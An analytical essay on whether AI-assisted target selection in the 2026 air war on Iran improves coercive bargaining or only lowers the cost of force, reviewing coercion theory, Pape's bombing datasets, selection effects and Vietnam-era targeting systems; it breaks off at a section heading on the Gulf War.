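# AI-enabled precision targeting: does it improve coercion or only lower the cost of using force?

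## What does it mean to coerce a state from the air?

AI-enabled precision targeting is the use of machine-learning software to find, rank and assign targets for guided weapons, with people approving the strikes. Armed forces adopted it because analysts take a long time to search images and intercepted signals by hand, check what they find, and match each target to a weapon. The best-known system is the Maven Smart System, from the American company Palantir. The United States used it in the air war that it and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, according to a White House count cited in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

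Speed of that kind might make opponents more likely to give in, or it might only make attacks easier to order. Distinguishing these two effects requires some concepts, most of them about sixty years old.

### Coercion, brute force and deterrence

Schelling's 1966 chapter *The Diplomacy of Violence* distinguishes brute force from coercion. An attacker with enough strength can seize something by brute force, whatever its owner wants. In coercion, the attacker uses threats or limited force so that the owner chooses to hand it over while still able to resist.

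Israel's 1981 air raid on Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor was brute force, because it required no decision from Baghdad. Mueller, in *The Essence of Coercive Air Power*, a primer for military planners, points out that Israel wanted the reactor gone and presumably did not expect the raid to change Iraq's ambitions. Ten years later, a US-led coalition bombed Iraq to get its army out of occupied Kuwait. That was largely coercion, since Saddam Hussein could have ordered a withdrawal at any point. If he refused, the coalition could drive the army out with a ground invasion.

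The same bomb can be used to destroy a target or to coerce a government, and is often used for both. The difference matters for measuring success. Photographs taken the next morning can show whether a raid like Osirak destroyed its target, but not whether coercion worked, because that depends on a decision by people who can still refuse.

Coercion is either deterrence, which keeps an opponent from acting, or compellence, which makes it change what it is doing. *Coercion Theory* (Biddle 2020) illustrates both with the Gulf War. The United States sent troops to Saudi Arabia in 1990 to deter an Iraqi invasion of that country, and the strikes on Iraq in January 1991 were meant to compel Iraq to withdraw from Kuwait.

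Compellence is generally harder than deterrence. A deterrent threat can sit unused for decades, and the state being deterred can always claim that it never meant to attack. Schelling argues in *The Art of Commitment* that a compellent threat usually has to be put into action before anyone believes it. It needs a deadline long enough for the target to comply but short enough to force it to. It also has to make clear how much compliance is enough, because a demand to "go back" leaves open how far, while a demand to "stop" is clear. The target also has to give way in public. Biddle cites work showing that powerful states tend to underrate how much their targets care about that humiliation, and so offer too little in exchange. Most of the bombing campaigns relevant to AI targeting have been attempts at compellence.

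### Two beliefs

Why would a government that can still fight decide to give in? Mueller puts the choice into a line of algebra. Slightly condensed, the target complies when

value of complying > p × (value of resisting and winning) + (1 − p) × (value of resisting and losing)

Each value is benefits minus costs as the target sees them, and p is the chance it gives itself of resisting successfully.

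Suppose a government values complying at −20, resisting and winning at +60, and resisting and losing at −60, and thinks it has an even chance of winning. The expected value of resisting is 0, which is better than −20, so the government resists. If the attacker then threatens bombing that would lower the value of resisting by 30, win or lose, the expected value falls to −30 and complying looks better.

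That only holds if the bombing stops when the government complies. If the government expects the same 30 of damage either way, complying falls to −50 while resisting stays at −30. Resisting is then better by the same margin as at the start, so the government holds out. Damage that it expects whatever it does, however heavy, doesn't affect the comparison.

Coercion requires the target to believe both that resisting will be worse than complying and that complying will end the attack. In Schelling's example, a gunman's threat of "One more step and I shoot" works only if the other person assumes they won't be shot if they stop. In deterrence, each day without an attack confirms this assurance, but in compellence the target has to concede before it learns whether the attacker will keep its word or make a second demand. Bargaining theorists have since formalized this problem.

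Faster targeting may well make the threat of further strikes more frightening, but it is hard to see how it makes the promise to stop more believable, since that depends on the attacker's record and aims. Speed could also weaken the threat. For Schelling, the power to hurt works best when held in reserve, because the expectation of more damage is what moves people. A campaign that destroys what the opponent values within two weeks leaves it with less to protect by conceding.

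### Four ways to extract a concession

Air strategists have proposed four main theories of what bombing should do to a government. *The Politics of Coercion* (Hinman 2002), a study by a US Air Force officer, traces each theory to its main author.

Punishment, the oldest strategy of coercive bombing, increases the harm a state suffers by resisting. The Italian air theorist Giulio Douhet argued in the 1920s that bombing cities would terrify people into demanding surrender or overthrowing their rulers. American airmen in the 1930s preferred to hit the key points of an industrial economy, which would hurt civilians less directly and also cut war production. But the people who suffer rarely make the decisions. Rulers who care about what is at stake let the population bear the suffering, and the secret police are a more immediate threat to would-be rebels than the bombers are.

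A risk strategy applies the same kind of pressure as punishment, but gradually. The attacker starts small, escalates, and holds back the most damaging attacks, so that the target concedes for fear of losing what it still has. Hinman attributes the idea to Schelling and considers Operation Rolling Thunder, the American bombing of North Vietnam from 1965 to 1968, a botched attempt at it, because President Johnson turned the pressure on and off and Hanoi concluded that it could outlast him. Many scholars consider risk too similar to punishment to be a separate strategy.

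Decapitation targets leaders and their means of command. The US Air Force colonel John Warden, who drew up an early plan for the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, wanted to hit leadership, communications and selected economic targets at once, so that the ruler, paralysed and afraid for his life and regime, would give in. This is hard to reconcile with the second belief. Mueller observes that conceding can look like a death sentence to enemy leaders, who may then resist however much damage they suffer. A leader whom the attacker is trying to kill has little reason to expect that conceding will save him. Killing him may also remove the one person able to order a concession and have it obeyed.

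Denial lowers p by wrecking the opponent's military plan, usually through attacks on its forces and their supplies, until the government sees that fighting on will not get it what it wants. In the invented example, cutting p from a half to a quarter lowers resistance to −30, as the extra bombing did, but without adding any suffering to the calculation.

The political scientist Robert Pape is the best-known advocate of denial. In *Hammer and Anvil*, a 2022 restatement of his theory, he draws on 40 air campaigns between the First World War and 1991 and finds that coercion, when it works, works mostly through denial. He compares Rolling Thunder with the American bombing of North Vietnam in 1972, which killed fewer civilians and did less economic damage but had modest success where Rolling Thunder had none. The later bombing worked better because North Vietnam had switched from guerrilla warfare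 to a conventional invasion of the South, and an invading army needs fuel, roads and massed troops, all of which aircraft can hit.

Denial has its own difficulties. By Pape's own account, even successful coercion takes nearly as long and costs nearly as much as fighting to the end. Hinman adds that the attacker has to work out the enemy's strategy, assuming it has one. He also thinks Pape dismisses the other three strategies far too quickly. Mueller notes that Pape's verdict on punishment rests on cases where the stakes were extremely high, so the results might differ for milder demands. According to War on the Rocks, early reviewers often found the four categories too mechanistic. In real campaigns the strategies overlap. Bombing a power station, for example, both hurts civilians and hampers the army.

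The choice of strategy matters a good deal for AI targeting. Pape argues that precision weapons made massed troops far easier to destroy but did not make strikes on leaders or economies more coercive. If he is right, software that finds more targets should help most against an opponent that relies on a large army in the field, and least against one that can achieve its goals by other means.

### From the strike to the decision

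While teaching at the US Air Force's school for strategists in the early 1990s, Pape divided every air strategy into targets, a mechanism, and a political outcome. The mechanism is the reason destroying the targets should lead the opposing government to make the intended choice. Ehrhard (1995), in *Making the Connection*, a thesis from the same school, reports that Pape wanted officers to stop fixating on "servicing targets".

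In air coercion, force destroys targets, and their destruction leads to a political decision through some mechanism. For example, aircraft destroy the bridges behind an invading army, fuel stops reaching the front, and the offensive stalls. The invading government then concludes that it cannot hold the territory and offers to withdraw. The military's "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the damage, covers only the first half of this process, and AI targeting works within that half.

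Strategies have usually gone wrong in the second half. Mueller describes the history of air power theory as full of faulty or incomplete mechanisms, many of which depended on enemy societies collapsing under bombing, when those societies proved fairly resilient. Ehrhard added that strikes produce political outcomes among the target's leaders, in the attacker's domestic politics, and among third countries, and that a strategist has to consider all three.

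The 2026 war on Iran shows that a bombing campaign can go very well militarily and still bring poor political results. By the White House's count, the 13,000 targets included more than 2,000 for command and control and 1,500 for air defence. But two weeks in, with 6,000 targets hit, ChinaTalk's *Iran* described a poor political return: the regime had not fallen, about 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium lay somewhere under the rubble, the Strait of Hormuz was closed, and oil was at $100 a barrel. In July, Breaking Defense's *Iran was the most successful failure in US airpower history* (2026) judged that six weeks of bombing and months of diplomacy had led to a deal, then in its final negotiations, that looked like a draw at best and in many ways favoured Iran.

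*Iran in the Box* (2026), written during the bombing, disputes that a mechanism was missing. It argues that the strikes on missiles, ships, leaders and economic assets formed a single coercive strategy, meant to build lasting leverage over Iran rather than bring down its government at once. That would be a mechanism, and the terms Iran eventually accepts will be the evidence for or against it.

CSIS's *Would Air Strikes Against Iran Work?* makes a more general defence of air power. It credits air power with stunning results when the objectives suit it, citing Israel's killing of an Iranian nuclear scientist in June 2025 and Ukraine's drone attack on Russian strategic aircraft. These are fair examples, but they are brute force, where the chain stops at the second link because nothing further is needed.

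### What would count as an improvement

AI targeting improves coercion only if, for similar demands and opponents, concessions become more frequent, larger, quicker or more lasting.

The condition about similar demands is the most important, because Mueller thinks the coercer's demand matters more than anything else. Almost nothing will persuade a state to give up its survival, but light pressure may win something trivial. He mentions the American grain embargo after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. We can learn little about embargoes from its failure to get the Soviet army out, because the pressure was so small compared with the demand. In the same way, a government that used AI targeting only to press small demands on weak opponents would have a good record, but not because of the software. Even the same country can be a different opponent a few years later, as the two Vietnam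 campaigns show.

The test includes "larger" because targets often grant part of a demand, and a simple count of wins and losses hides this. It includes "more lasting" because a concession can lapse, as North Vietnam's did after several years. A concession the target would have made anyway does not count, because the pressure must have produced it.

Hitting more targets does not by itself improve coercion, and neither does getting the same concession for less money. A cheaper campaign benefits whoever pays for it and may change how often governments go to war, but that is separate from making coercion more effective.

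### Which costs fall

The cost of using force is the lives, money, staff time, weapons and political support that an attacker spends or loses. AI clearly affects some of these and has little effect on others.

AI most clearly reduces staff time. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, is reported by the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw as saying that preparing a thousand targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq took fifty to a hundred analysts six months, while one person did the equivalent in two weeks in 2026. If he is right, labour fell by a factor of roughly 600 to 1,200. Sankar has a product to sell, and the figure covers only target selection, but even a much smaller reduction would be large. Planning time also falls. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* quotes a Washington Post account of Maven turning weeks of battle planning into real-time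 work.

The argument that AI targeting lowers the risk to aircrews is less direct. Software that finds air defences sooner should let an attacker destroy them sooner. But the risk was already low. *Air Power as a Coercive Instrument*, a late-1990s RAND study by Byman, Waxman and Larson, gave the small risk to American lives as a main reason why politicians prefer air strikes to ground combat. Against an opponent with weak defences, there is little risk left to reduce.

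AI may not reduce the other burdens of using force at all. Each target still needs a weapon, so a longer target list uses up munitions faster. The opponent can still hit back at targets it chooses. Iran aimed at energy plants, ports and logistics hubs in the Gulf. Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026) describes this as a deliberate choice of targets where strikes would have disproportionate economic, political and psychological effects. Those attacks and the closure of Hormuz were Iran's own coercion, and no saving in analysts' time could offset the harm they did. A government that orders strikes also still bears the political consequences. On the first day of the war a bomb hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 170 people, mostly students. US officials told the New York Times that a continuing investigation had found the United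 States responsible. Critics blamed errors from relying too heavily on AI.

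## How often has bombing made governments give in?

Governments have given in to bombing, or the threat of it, in a little more than a third of the coercion attempts that political scientists have counted. AI-enabled targeting would have to exceed that rate to count as an improvement. The rate comes from a few hand-built datasets, whose compilers had to decide what counts as an attempt, what counts as giving in, and what else might explain the result.

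### Pape's count

The best-known dataset is the one Pape used to argue for denial in *Bombing to Win* (1996). He set out to cover every attempt at coercion with strategic air power from 1917 to 1991 and found 33, of which 14 (42 percent) succeeded.

Pape kept an attempt only if the coercer asked for something important, such as territory, a ceasefire or surrender. Like Mueller, he thinks we learn little from cases where the coercer wins a trivial demand. This rule excluded much of Britain's "air policing" in the Middle East between the world wars, when the Royal Air Force bombed tribes over taxes and fines. In 1934 it bombed the Quteibi tribesmen of Aden to make their leaders hand over some caravan raiders and five hundred dollars. Pape also left out cases where one side had a monopoly of force, and cases where nobody can show that the target understood the threat. He excluded President Truman's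 move of B-29 bombers to Britain during the Berlin blockade because he found no evidence that the Soviets read it as a threat to attack.

Some accounts say Pape's book covers 33 cases and others say 40, because he split seven of its 33 bombing campaigns into two cases each. He tested his theory on decisions, and when a target's situation changed during a campaign, its leaders faced a new decision. The bombing of Germany, for example, became one case for 1942 to 1944 and another for 1945. Of the 40 cases, 16 were successes, or 40 percent.

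For each case, Pape rated the target's civilian and military vulnerability from low to very high. Civilian vulnerability is how much the population stood to suffer. "High" means that at least 1 percent might die despite the best countermeasures, and "very high" means at least 5 percent. Military vulnerability is how much reason the target's leaders had to doubt that they could take or hold the disputed territory. At "medium", extra measures such as further mobilization could still secure the territory. At "high", even those measures might not be enough, and at "very high", defeat was close to certain. Pape counted an attempt as successful if the target met the demands before its final defeat.

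| | Military vulnerability high or very high | Military vulnerability low or medium | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian vulnerability high or very high | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 16 (50%) |
| Civilian vulnerability low or medium | 8 of 9 | 0 of 15 | 8 of 24 (33%) |
| All | 14 of 17 (82%) | 2 of 23 (9%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

The success rate varies modestly with the danger to civilians and enormously with the target's military position. The modest difference comes from four nuclear cases, all of them successes: Japan in August 1945, the Korean War in 1953, the Soviet threat to Britain and France during the Suez crisis of 1956, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Conventional coercion succeeded in 12 of the other 36 cases, a rate of 33 percent whether or not civilians were in great danger. It failed in all 21 of the conventional cases where the target could still hope to hold on militarily.

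A pattern across 40 cases can't show why leaders conceded, so Pape also traced decisions over time in five large campaigns, against Germany, Japan, Korea, Vietnam and Iraq. Hurting civilians was a major part of the attacker's strategy in the first four and a minor part against Iraq. He could not link this harm to any concession. Bombing killed nearly 1 percent of the German and Japanese populations and made about a fifth homeless, but the public in neither country pressed the government to surrender. Pape concludes that civilians respond to light bombing with anger and to heavy bombing with apathy.

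Risk strategies did no better. Domestic politics usually prevent the governments that choose them from doing anything harsher, so their threats to escalate aren't very credible. Decapitation failed for more practical reasons. Leaders are hard to kill, a successor may be no readier to concede, and cutting a ruler off from his army for a few days matters only if other forces are ready to take advantage.

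Attackers seriously pursued denial in all five campaigns and won concessions in four, though Pape calls the gains minor in three of those. In November 1951 China conceded a small area in Korea, then fought for another twenty months over the other demands. Japan surrendered when it was close to total defeat. Germany fought until the Allies had overrun it. Only Iraq gave up the main thing at stake, when it agreed in 1991 to leave Kuwait. Pape credits denial because governments conceded after they lost hope of military success, not after the worst suffering.

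He also offers an explanation for why air forces kept choosing strategies that failed. In thousands of planning documents, he found many studies of how to destroy a set of targets, but none with more than a page on how destroying them would bring about the intended political change.

### Fifty-three attempts

Horowitz and Reiter (2001), in *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?*, extended the period to 1999 and counted 53 attempts, of which 19 (36 percent) succeeded. Reason's *Why Bombing Syria Isn't Likely to Work* reports these figures and the definitions behind them. An attempt succeeds if the target does as demanded under threat alone or gives in shortly after an attack. It fails if the attacker makes a threat and doesn't carry it out, stops bombing before the target yields, or utterly destroys the target before it yields.

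Sorting cases into boxes, as Pape did, becomes difficult when several causes operate at once. Horowitz and Reiter used a probit model, a standard method for outcomes that are either yes or no. The model gives each attempt a score, which is a weighted sum of its features:

score = a + b × (military vulnerability) + c × (civilian vulnerability) + d × (demand for new leaders) + …

The model then converts the score into a probability of success, which is the share of a standard normal distribution (the bell curve) that lies below the score. A score of 0 means 50 percent, and a score of −0.36 happens to mean 36 percent. The computer searches for the weights that make the observed successes and failures most likely. Each weight estimates the effect of one feature when the others stay the same, and the researcher checks whether it is further from zero than chance would explain.

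Horowitz and Reiter tested three hypotheses about coercion and found support for two. As they expected, greater military vulnerability in the target raised the chances of success, while greater civilian vulnerability had no effect. Attackers also did worse when they demanded a change of leadership, as expected. The target's type of government made no difference, although they had expected it to matter, as it might if elected leaders felt their citizens' suffering sooner than dictators do.

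The weights in this example are invented to illustrate how these findings combine. Suppose an ordinary attempt scores −0.36, a demand for new leaders subtracts 1.14, and a marked rise in military vulnerability adds 0.8. That rise increases the chance of success from 36 to 67 percent for the ordinary attempt, but only from 7 to 24 percent for the attempt to remove the leaders. So even if software that finds targets faster does make armies more vulnerable, how much that helps the attacker depends heavily on what the attacker demands.

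The agreement with Pape is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two datasets cover largely the same wars. Fifty-three campaigns is also a small sample. Even if AI targeting raised the success rate from 36 to 50 percent, a large improvement, researchers would need about 95 AI-assisted campaigns to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual threshold of statistical significance. At the twentieth century's rate of bombing campaigns, that would take nearly 150 years. And if the software changed nothing, three campaigns in a row would still all fail about a quarter of the time. Counting wins and losses in a handful of recent wars therefore can't settle whether AI helps. Evidence on what the targeted governments decided, and why, is much more useful.

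### What later studies added

Later statisticians have mostly asked narrower questions. Allen (2007), in *Time Bombs*, studied what ends a bombing campaign. A campaign can end because the target concedes or because the attacker gives up, and she used competing-risks analysis to estimate separately what makes each ending more likely on any given day. In campaigns from 1917 to 1999, a democratic government on either side made a difference. Horowitz and Reiter had found no effect from the target's regime, but the results can be compatible, since a factor may change how long a campaign lasts without changing who prevails.

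*Air Campaign Duration and the Interaction of Air and Ground Forces* argues that ground troops may lengthen selective air campaigns, as distinct from less discriminate ones. In *Bombing to Bargain?*, Allen and Vincent (2011) studied NATO's 78-day bombing campaign over Kosovo and found that mediation mattered alongside the intensity and duration of the bombing.

This work mainly challenges Pape on punishment. *Understanding the impact of air power* (Allen and Martinez Machain 2019) introduced a new dataset on air power in wars between states from 1914 to 2003, partly to make cases more comparable. Allen and Martinez Machain's summary of their research, *The U.S. just bombed 3 sites in Syria* (2018), reports that air strategies do better when they combine denial with punishment of the public and the regime. If so, punishment helps, at least as a supplement to denial. But a government that uses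 all of these strategies at once probably also cares a lot about winning, and the target may be responding to that.

### Disputed cases

Many critics dispute Pape's reading of particular wars. Mace, a US Air Force officer whose article is also titled *Bombing to Win*, thinks punishment ended the war with Japan, since Tokyo held out until the atomic bombs fell. He also thinks China and North Korea settled the Korean War only after two years of punishment from the air. Pape attributes little of Japan's surrender to the fire raids, because the naval blockade had already shut down the main industries. He thinks the raids gained their reputation because burned acreage was easy to measure.

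The bombing of North Vietnam from 1965 to 1968 is also disputed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *More Bogus Charges Against Airpower* objects that the campaign was a halfhearted attempt to cut supply lines, not strategic bombing, because about 90 percent of the targets were related to transport. Kosovo, which came after the book, is disputed too. Pape concedes that it may be the one case in a century where punishing civilians worked, but he thinks fear of a ground invasion explains it better.

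Pape's general answer is that disputes over one or two cases cannot refute the theory. It gets 37 of 40 outcomes right, and would have to be wrong in more than ten further cases to fail the usual test against chance. That test compares the theory with a coin flip, but predicting failure every time would have got 24 right. The theory still does far better than that, so the pattern is real enough.

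The meaning of this result is less clear. A rating of "very high" military vulnerability means that the leaders were almost certain to lose the territory, so the central finding is close to the claim that governments concede once they know they have lost. Aircraft did not always put them in that position. Poland in 1939 and the Netherlands in 1940 both count as successes, but German armies were well inside both countries by the time they gave in. Pape himself notes that air power alone may not account for many of the outcomes. His 82 percent is the rate at which nearly beaten opponents conceded. An attacker who sets out to deny the enemy its objectives has worse odds, because most of the difficulty lies in getting the enemy into that position.

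One remedy is to measure air power in a way that doesn't depend on how the war went. *Command of the skies* uses data on every country's fighter and attack aircraft from 1973 to 2013 to estimate which side in any pair of states would probably win control of the air. This expected advantage significantly affects coercive behaviour, which suggests that air power matters in its own right, though controlling the sky is a different ability from finding targets on the ground.

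### Did the army or the air force do it?

Mace's larger complaint is that Pape judged air operations in isolation. The Allied bomber offensive did not coerce Germany, but it forced the German air force to keep planes at home, which helped the Allies land in Normandy. Venable and Lukasik (2021), in *'Bombing to Win' at 25*, make a similar point about how Pape defines success. He codes the bombing of Germany in 1945 as a failure because Allied and Soviet troops had to fight all the way to Berlin, however much easier the bombing made their advance. They cite the historian Adam Tooze, who calls the attacks on German transport after September 1944 devastating.

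Pape argues in his book that the raids on German transport did decisive damage only where armies were already closing in. When the Allies first bombed the railways heavily, in the autumn of 1944, Germany moved workers from arms factories to repairs and kept coal moving at about half the August rate. Shipments from Upper Silesia, in the east, where nobody had been bombing the railways, fell to a tenth of the August rate only after the Soviet army advanced through the region. Shipments from the Ruhr, in the west, fell to a similar level in early 1945, when the advance on the ground had brought many smaller tactical aircraft within reach.

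The two sides are partly answering different questions. Mace, Venable and Lukasik ask how much bombing helps to win a war, while Pape asks whether it makes a government quit before it has lost. Bombing can do a lot to help win a war yet almost nothing to make the government quit early, as seems to have happened in Germany.

A fairer criticism is that yes-or-no coding hides partial concessions. China's small concession in 1951 and Iraq's agreement to leave Kuwait each count as one success. According to Venable and Lukasik, Byman and Waxman fault Pape for giving strategic bombing no credit when it reinforces other pressures. Yes-or-no coding also ignores time, so if faster targeting won the same concessions in half as many weeks, the success rates in this literature would not change.

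### The governments that conceded before the bombs fell

All these counts share a deeper problem, a selection effect. The governments that are bombed are not a random sample of those threatened with bombing.

Suppose 100 governments each receive a demand backed by a credible threat of bombing. Sixty concede at once because they care little about the issue or know they would lose. The other 40 refuse and are bombed, and 10 of them then concede. A scholar who studies bombing campaigns finds 10 successes in 40, a rate of 25 percent. But 70 of the 100 governments gave in. Even if 20 of those would have done so without air power, it produced 50 concessions, of which the scholar's dataset contains at most 10.

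Gurantz (2022), in *Does punishment work?*, argues that punishment has a bad reputation because scholars looked at famous bombing campaigns, in which the threat of punishment had already failed. Scholars of nuclear deterrence instead studied diplomacy under a threat that nobody carried out. Gurantz wants air power theorists to do the same.

Pape's own data offer some support. In four of his cases, the target had to decide under threat, but the coercer was not bombing it: Britain and France over Czechoslovakia in 1938, over Poland in 1939 and at Suez, and the Soviet Union over Cuba. Three of the four gave in. That is a much better record than bombing has, although two of the three successes involved nuclear weapons and the sample is very small.

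Pape considered what might be missing from the record. He finds almost no occasions when a state refrained from coercion that would probably have worked, and he thinks leaders instead err by expecting too much of it. This covers coercion that nobody tried, but not threats that his rules exclude because they worked too quietly or involved stakes that were too modest. According to Gurantz, Pape replies that states won't bother to use air power for modest stakes. Mueller counters that the United States usually uses coercive air power when its own stakes are not vital.

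Selection can also make air power look more effective than it is. Attackers tend to leave alone opponents they have no hope of coercing, and Pape expects states without military superiority to be deterred from trying. If the example included another 100 governments, so strong or so determined that nobody threatened them, there would be 70 concessions in 200 cases, and air power would look far less effective as a general tool. Nobody knows which way the historical record is biased overall, because there is no list of the threats that worked in private or the demands that were never made.

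The choice of strategy also depends on circumstances. Allen and Martinez Machain, who studied international crises from 1908 to 2006, found that states are more likely to rely on air strikes alone when they have less at stake. Some of the poor results of air-only campaigns may therefore come from attackers who were never very committed. *Denial vs. Punishment* (Nakao 2017) uses a formal model to show that the course of a war can also shape the strategy. Two sides each start with two military units, and in every round each side may attack the other's forces (denial), hurt its population (punishment) or surrender. Denial can destroy a unit, with odds that depend on relative strength, while punishment destroys none but does the enemy more harm. Evenly matched sides attack each other's forces. Once one side has little left to fight with, the other switches to punishment to speed up surrender.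 In a war like that, denial largely decides who wins and punishment affects how long it takes, so their success rates reflect different stages of the war and aren't directly comparable.

Selection could even hide an improvement due to AI. In the example of the first 100 governments, better targeting might make the threat more frightening, so that the 10 that used to concede under bombing concede beforehand. If 3 of the 30 that still refuse then give in under the improved bombing, total concessions rise from 70 to 73, while the success rate of bombing campaigns falls from 25 percent to 10 percent.

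## Did guided bombs and computers improve the record before AI?

Guided bombs were the last major improvement in air attack before AI. A guided bomb corrects its course after release, so a few aircraft can do work that once took hundreds. Like AI targeting, guided bombs were expected to destroy more targets sooner and at less risk. If they also made governments concede more often, AI targeting might do the same.

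The usual measure of bombing accuracy is the radius around the aim point within which half the bombs land. For an American B-17 in the Second World War, that radius was about 3,300 feet, and it took some 9,000 bombs from 1,500 aircraft to have a good chance of destroying one small target (Markham and Schmitt 2013, *Precision Air Warfare and the Law of Armed Conflict*). For the F-105, a common bomber in Vietnam, it was 447 feet (Dell and Querubin 2017, *Nation Building through Foreign Intervention*). Laser-guided bombs home on the reflection of a beam that a crew keeps on the target. They were accurate to 10 to 15 feet from 1968 onwards (Watts 2007, *Six Decades of Guided Munitions and Battle Networks*), but they need clear air. The Joint Direct Attack Munition, a $22,000 tail kit that steers an ordinary bomb by satellite signals, works through cloud and lands the bomb within 20 feet of the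 aim point at least half the time. It was first used in combat over Kosovo in 1999.

| Campaign | Guided share of bombs or strikes | Typical miss | Political outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Vietnam, 1965–68 | Almost none | About 450 feet, unguided | No concession |
| North Vietnam, 1972 | Under 1% over the whole war | 10–15 feet, laser-guided | Settlement in January 1973 that lasted about two years |
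| Iraq, 1991 | 8–9% | 10–15 feet, laser-guided | Iraq offered to leave Kuwait on conditions, then lost it to a ground offensive |
| Bosnia, 1995 | Over 90% of US ordnance | 10–15 feet, laser-guided | Peace agreement |
| Kosovo, 1999 | Almost a third | Under 20 feet, satellite-guided | Serbia withdrew after 78 days |
| Afghanistan, 2001 | 65% | Under 20 feet, satellite-guided | No concession; ground forces overthrew the Taliban |
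| Iraq, 2003 | 68% | Under 20 feet, satellite-guided | No concession; an invasion overthrew the government |

The shares for 2001 and 2003 come from Markham and Schmitt, the share for 1999 from Benitez and Pietrucha's *Political Airpower, Part II* (2016), and the share for Bosnia from Air & Space Forces Magazine. The accuracy of the best weapons improved about thirtyfold between the first campaign and the second and changed little afterwards. The main change after 1972 was that a larger share of weapons had this accuracy.

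Concessions did not increase with the use of guided weapons. The two campaigns in which guided weapons made up about two-thirds of the total won no concessions, but they are not a fair test of the weapons because the demands were so large. In 2001 the United States told the Taliban to hand over the leaders of al-Qaeda, their ally, or share their fate, and in 2003 it demanded that Saddam Hussein give up power. Bombing with any weapon has rarely won concessions that large. The individual wars are more informative than the trend.

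### Two campaigns against North Vietnam

Better American bombs in 1972 are an obvious rival explanation that Pape's comparison of Rolling Thunder with that year's bombing, known as Linebacker, has to address. Between 1965 and 1968, American crews flew 871 sorties against the Thanh Hoa bridge, south of Hanoi, and lost 11 aircraft without bringing it down. On 13 May 1972, a dozen F-4s with laser-guided bombs brought it down in a morning. Two days earlier, four F-4s had dropped eight laser-guided bombs on Hanoi's Paul Doumer bridge, and all eight hit.

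North Vietnam switched from guerrilla war to conventional invasion that same spring, so we can't tell from the two results alone which change mattered. In the mid-1960s, communist forces in the South needed only a few truckloads of outside supplies a day. Laser-guided bombs at that time would have brought down the bridges sooner and spared many aircrews, but so few supplies could still have crossed by ferry and ford. The divisions that invaded in 1972 needed more than that.

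If North Vietnam had invaded when the Americans had only unguided bombs, they would have had much more trouble destroying the bridges. But B-52s dropping unguided bombs did much of the damage to the invading army, alongside South Vietnamese troops, and flew most of the final raids in December 1972, before the settlement. The invasion therefore looks like the more important change, with guided bombs making the campaign quicker and cheaper.

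By 1972 Washington had also stopped insisting that North Vietnamese troops leave the South, which would have made a settlement easier to win with any kind of bomb. Byman and Waxman (2000), in *Kosovo and the Great Air Power Debate*, quote the historian Mark Clodfelter, who credits Linebacker's better result to revised American objectives as well as to Hanoi's conventional war.

### Bombing by sensor and by score

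Igloo White was one of two early attempts during the Vietnam War to use machines to help choose where bombs fell. The US Air Force ran it from 1967 to 1973 at a cost of about a billion dollars a year. Aircraft scattered microphones and seismic sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the roads through Laos that supplied the war in the South. Other aircraft relayed the signals to a centre in Thailand, where computers estimated a convoy's position and speed. Controllers then sent strike aircraft, whose crews sometimes bombed the coordinates without seeing a truck.

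Igloo White automated the first steps of the kill chain and found targets quickly, but battle damage assessment was guesswork because hardly anyone could go and look at the results. Air Force claims of destroyed trucks grew until they exceeded the number that American intelligence thought North Vietnam owned. In 1972 North Vietnam was still able to assemble the tanks and artillery for its invasion.

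The Hamlet Evaluation System is more useful as evidence because its design accidentally created an experiment. The United States used it to measure how secure each South Vietnamese hamlet was from the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents. From 1969, American advisers answered 169 questions about each hamlet, and a mainframe computer turned the answers into a grade from A (very secure) to E (very insecure). Planners used the grades, among other things, to allocate air strikes.

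The computer sorted most of the questions into 19 topics. For each topic it started with all five grades equally likely, then updated those probabilities with Bayes' rule, using officers' estimates of how probable each answer would be in a hamlet of each grade. (The officers disagreed widely, so the designers threw out the extreme estimates and averaged the rest.) The computer then calculated an expected score, with 5 points for an A down to 1 for an E, and rounded it to a whole number. It combined the 19 rounded scores into one grade, and nobody at the time saw the unrounded scores.

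Rounding turned a hamlet's score of 4.49 on a topic into a 4 and a score of 4.51 into a 5. Two such hamlets were nearly identical, but rounding could give the first a lower overall grade, and a lower grade led to more bombing. Dell and Querubin rebuilt the unrounded scores from archived data tapes and compared about 12,000 hamlets just above or just below a cutoff. Until American withdrawal, the share of months with strikes nearby was 4.4 percentage points higher for hamlets just below a cutoff than for those just above, against an average of 26 percent.

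The calculation is, in essence,

effect of bombing = (difference in outcome across the cutoff) ÷ (difference in bombing across the cutoff)

Villages just below the cutoff were about 4.5 percentage points more likely to have a Viet Cong guerrilla squad. Dividing that by the 4.4-point difference in bombing gives a little over 1, so going from no bombing to the average level of 26 percent raised the chance of a squad by about 27 points, where the average chance was 38 percent. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 49 points, but the whole interval is above zero, which counts against the bombing's advocates.

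The other results are consistent with this. An average level of bombing raised the probability of an active Viet Cong political organisation by 25 percentage points and of Viet Cong attacks by 9. It cut the probability of local government tax collection by 25 points and of access to primary school by 16. Military records and opinion surveys showed similar patterns. During a 1969 trial, when the computer's grades were not sent to planners, falling below a cutoff had no effect on bombing. This is good evidence that the grade itself caused the difference.

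The grades also set off a loop. Bombing made a hamlet less secure, which lowered its next grade, which made further bombing more likely.

American leaflets suggest why this failed as coercion. One warned villagers that if they supported the Viet Cong, their village would look like the flattened one in the picture. But unarmed villagers couldn't expel armed insurgents, so many had no way to comply and no reason to expect that good behaviour would protect them. The estimates describe strikes made on thin information, because planners with detailed intelligence about a valuable target would have bombed it whatever the grade. If AI provides better information, strikes might work better, but that wouldn't help much when the people being bombed cannot meet the demand.

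### The Gulf War and the missing launchers

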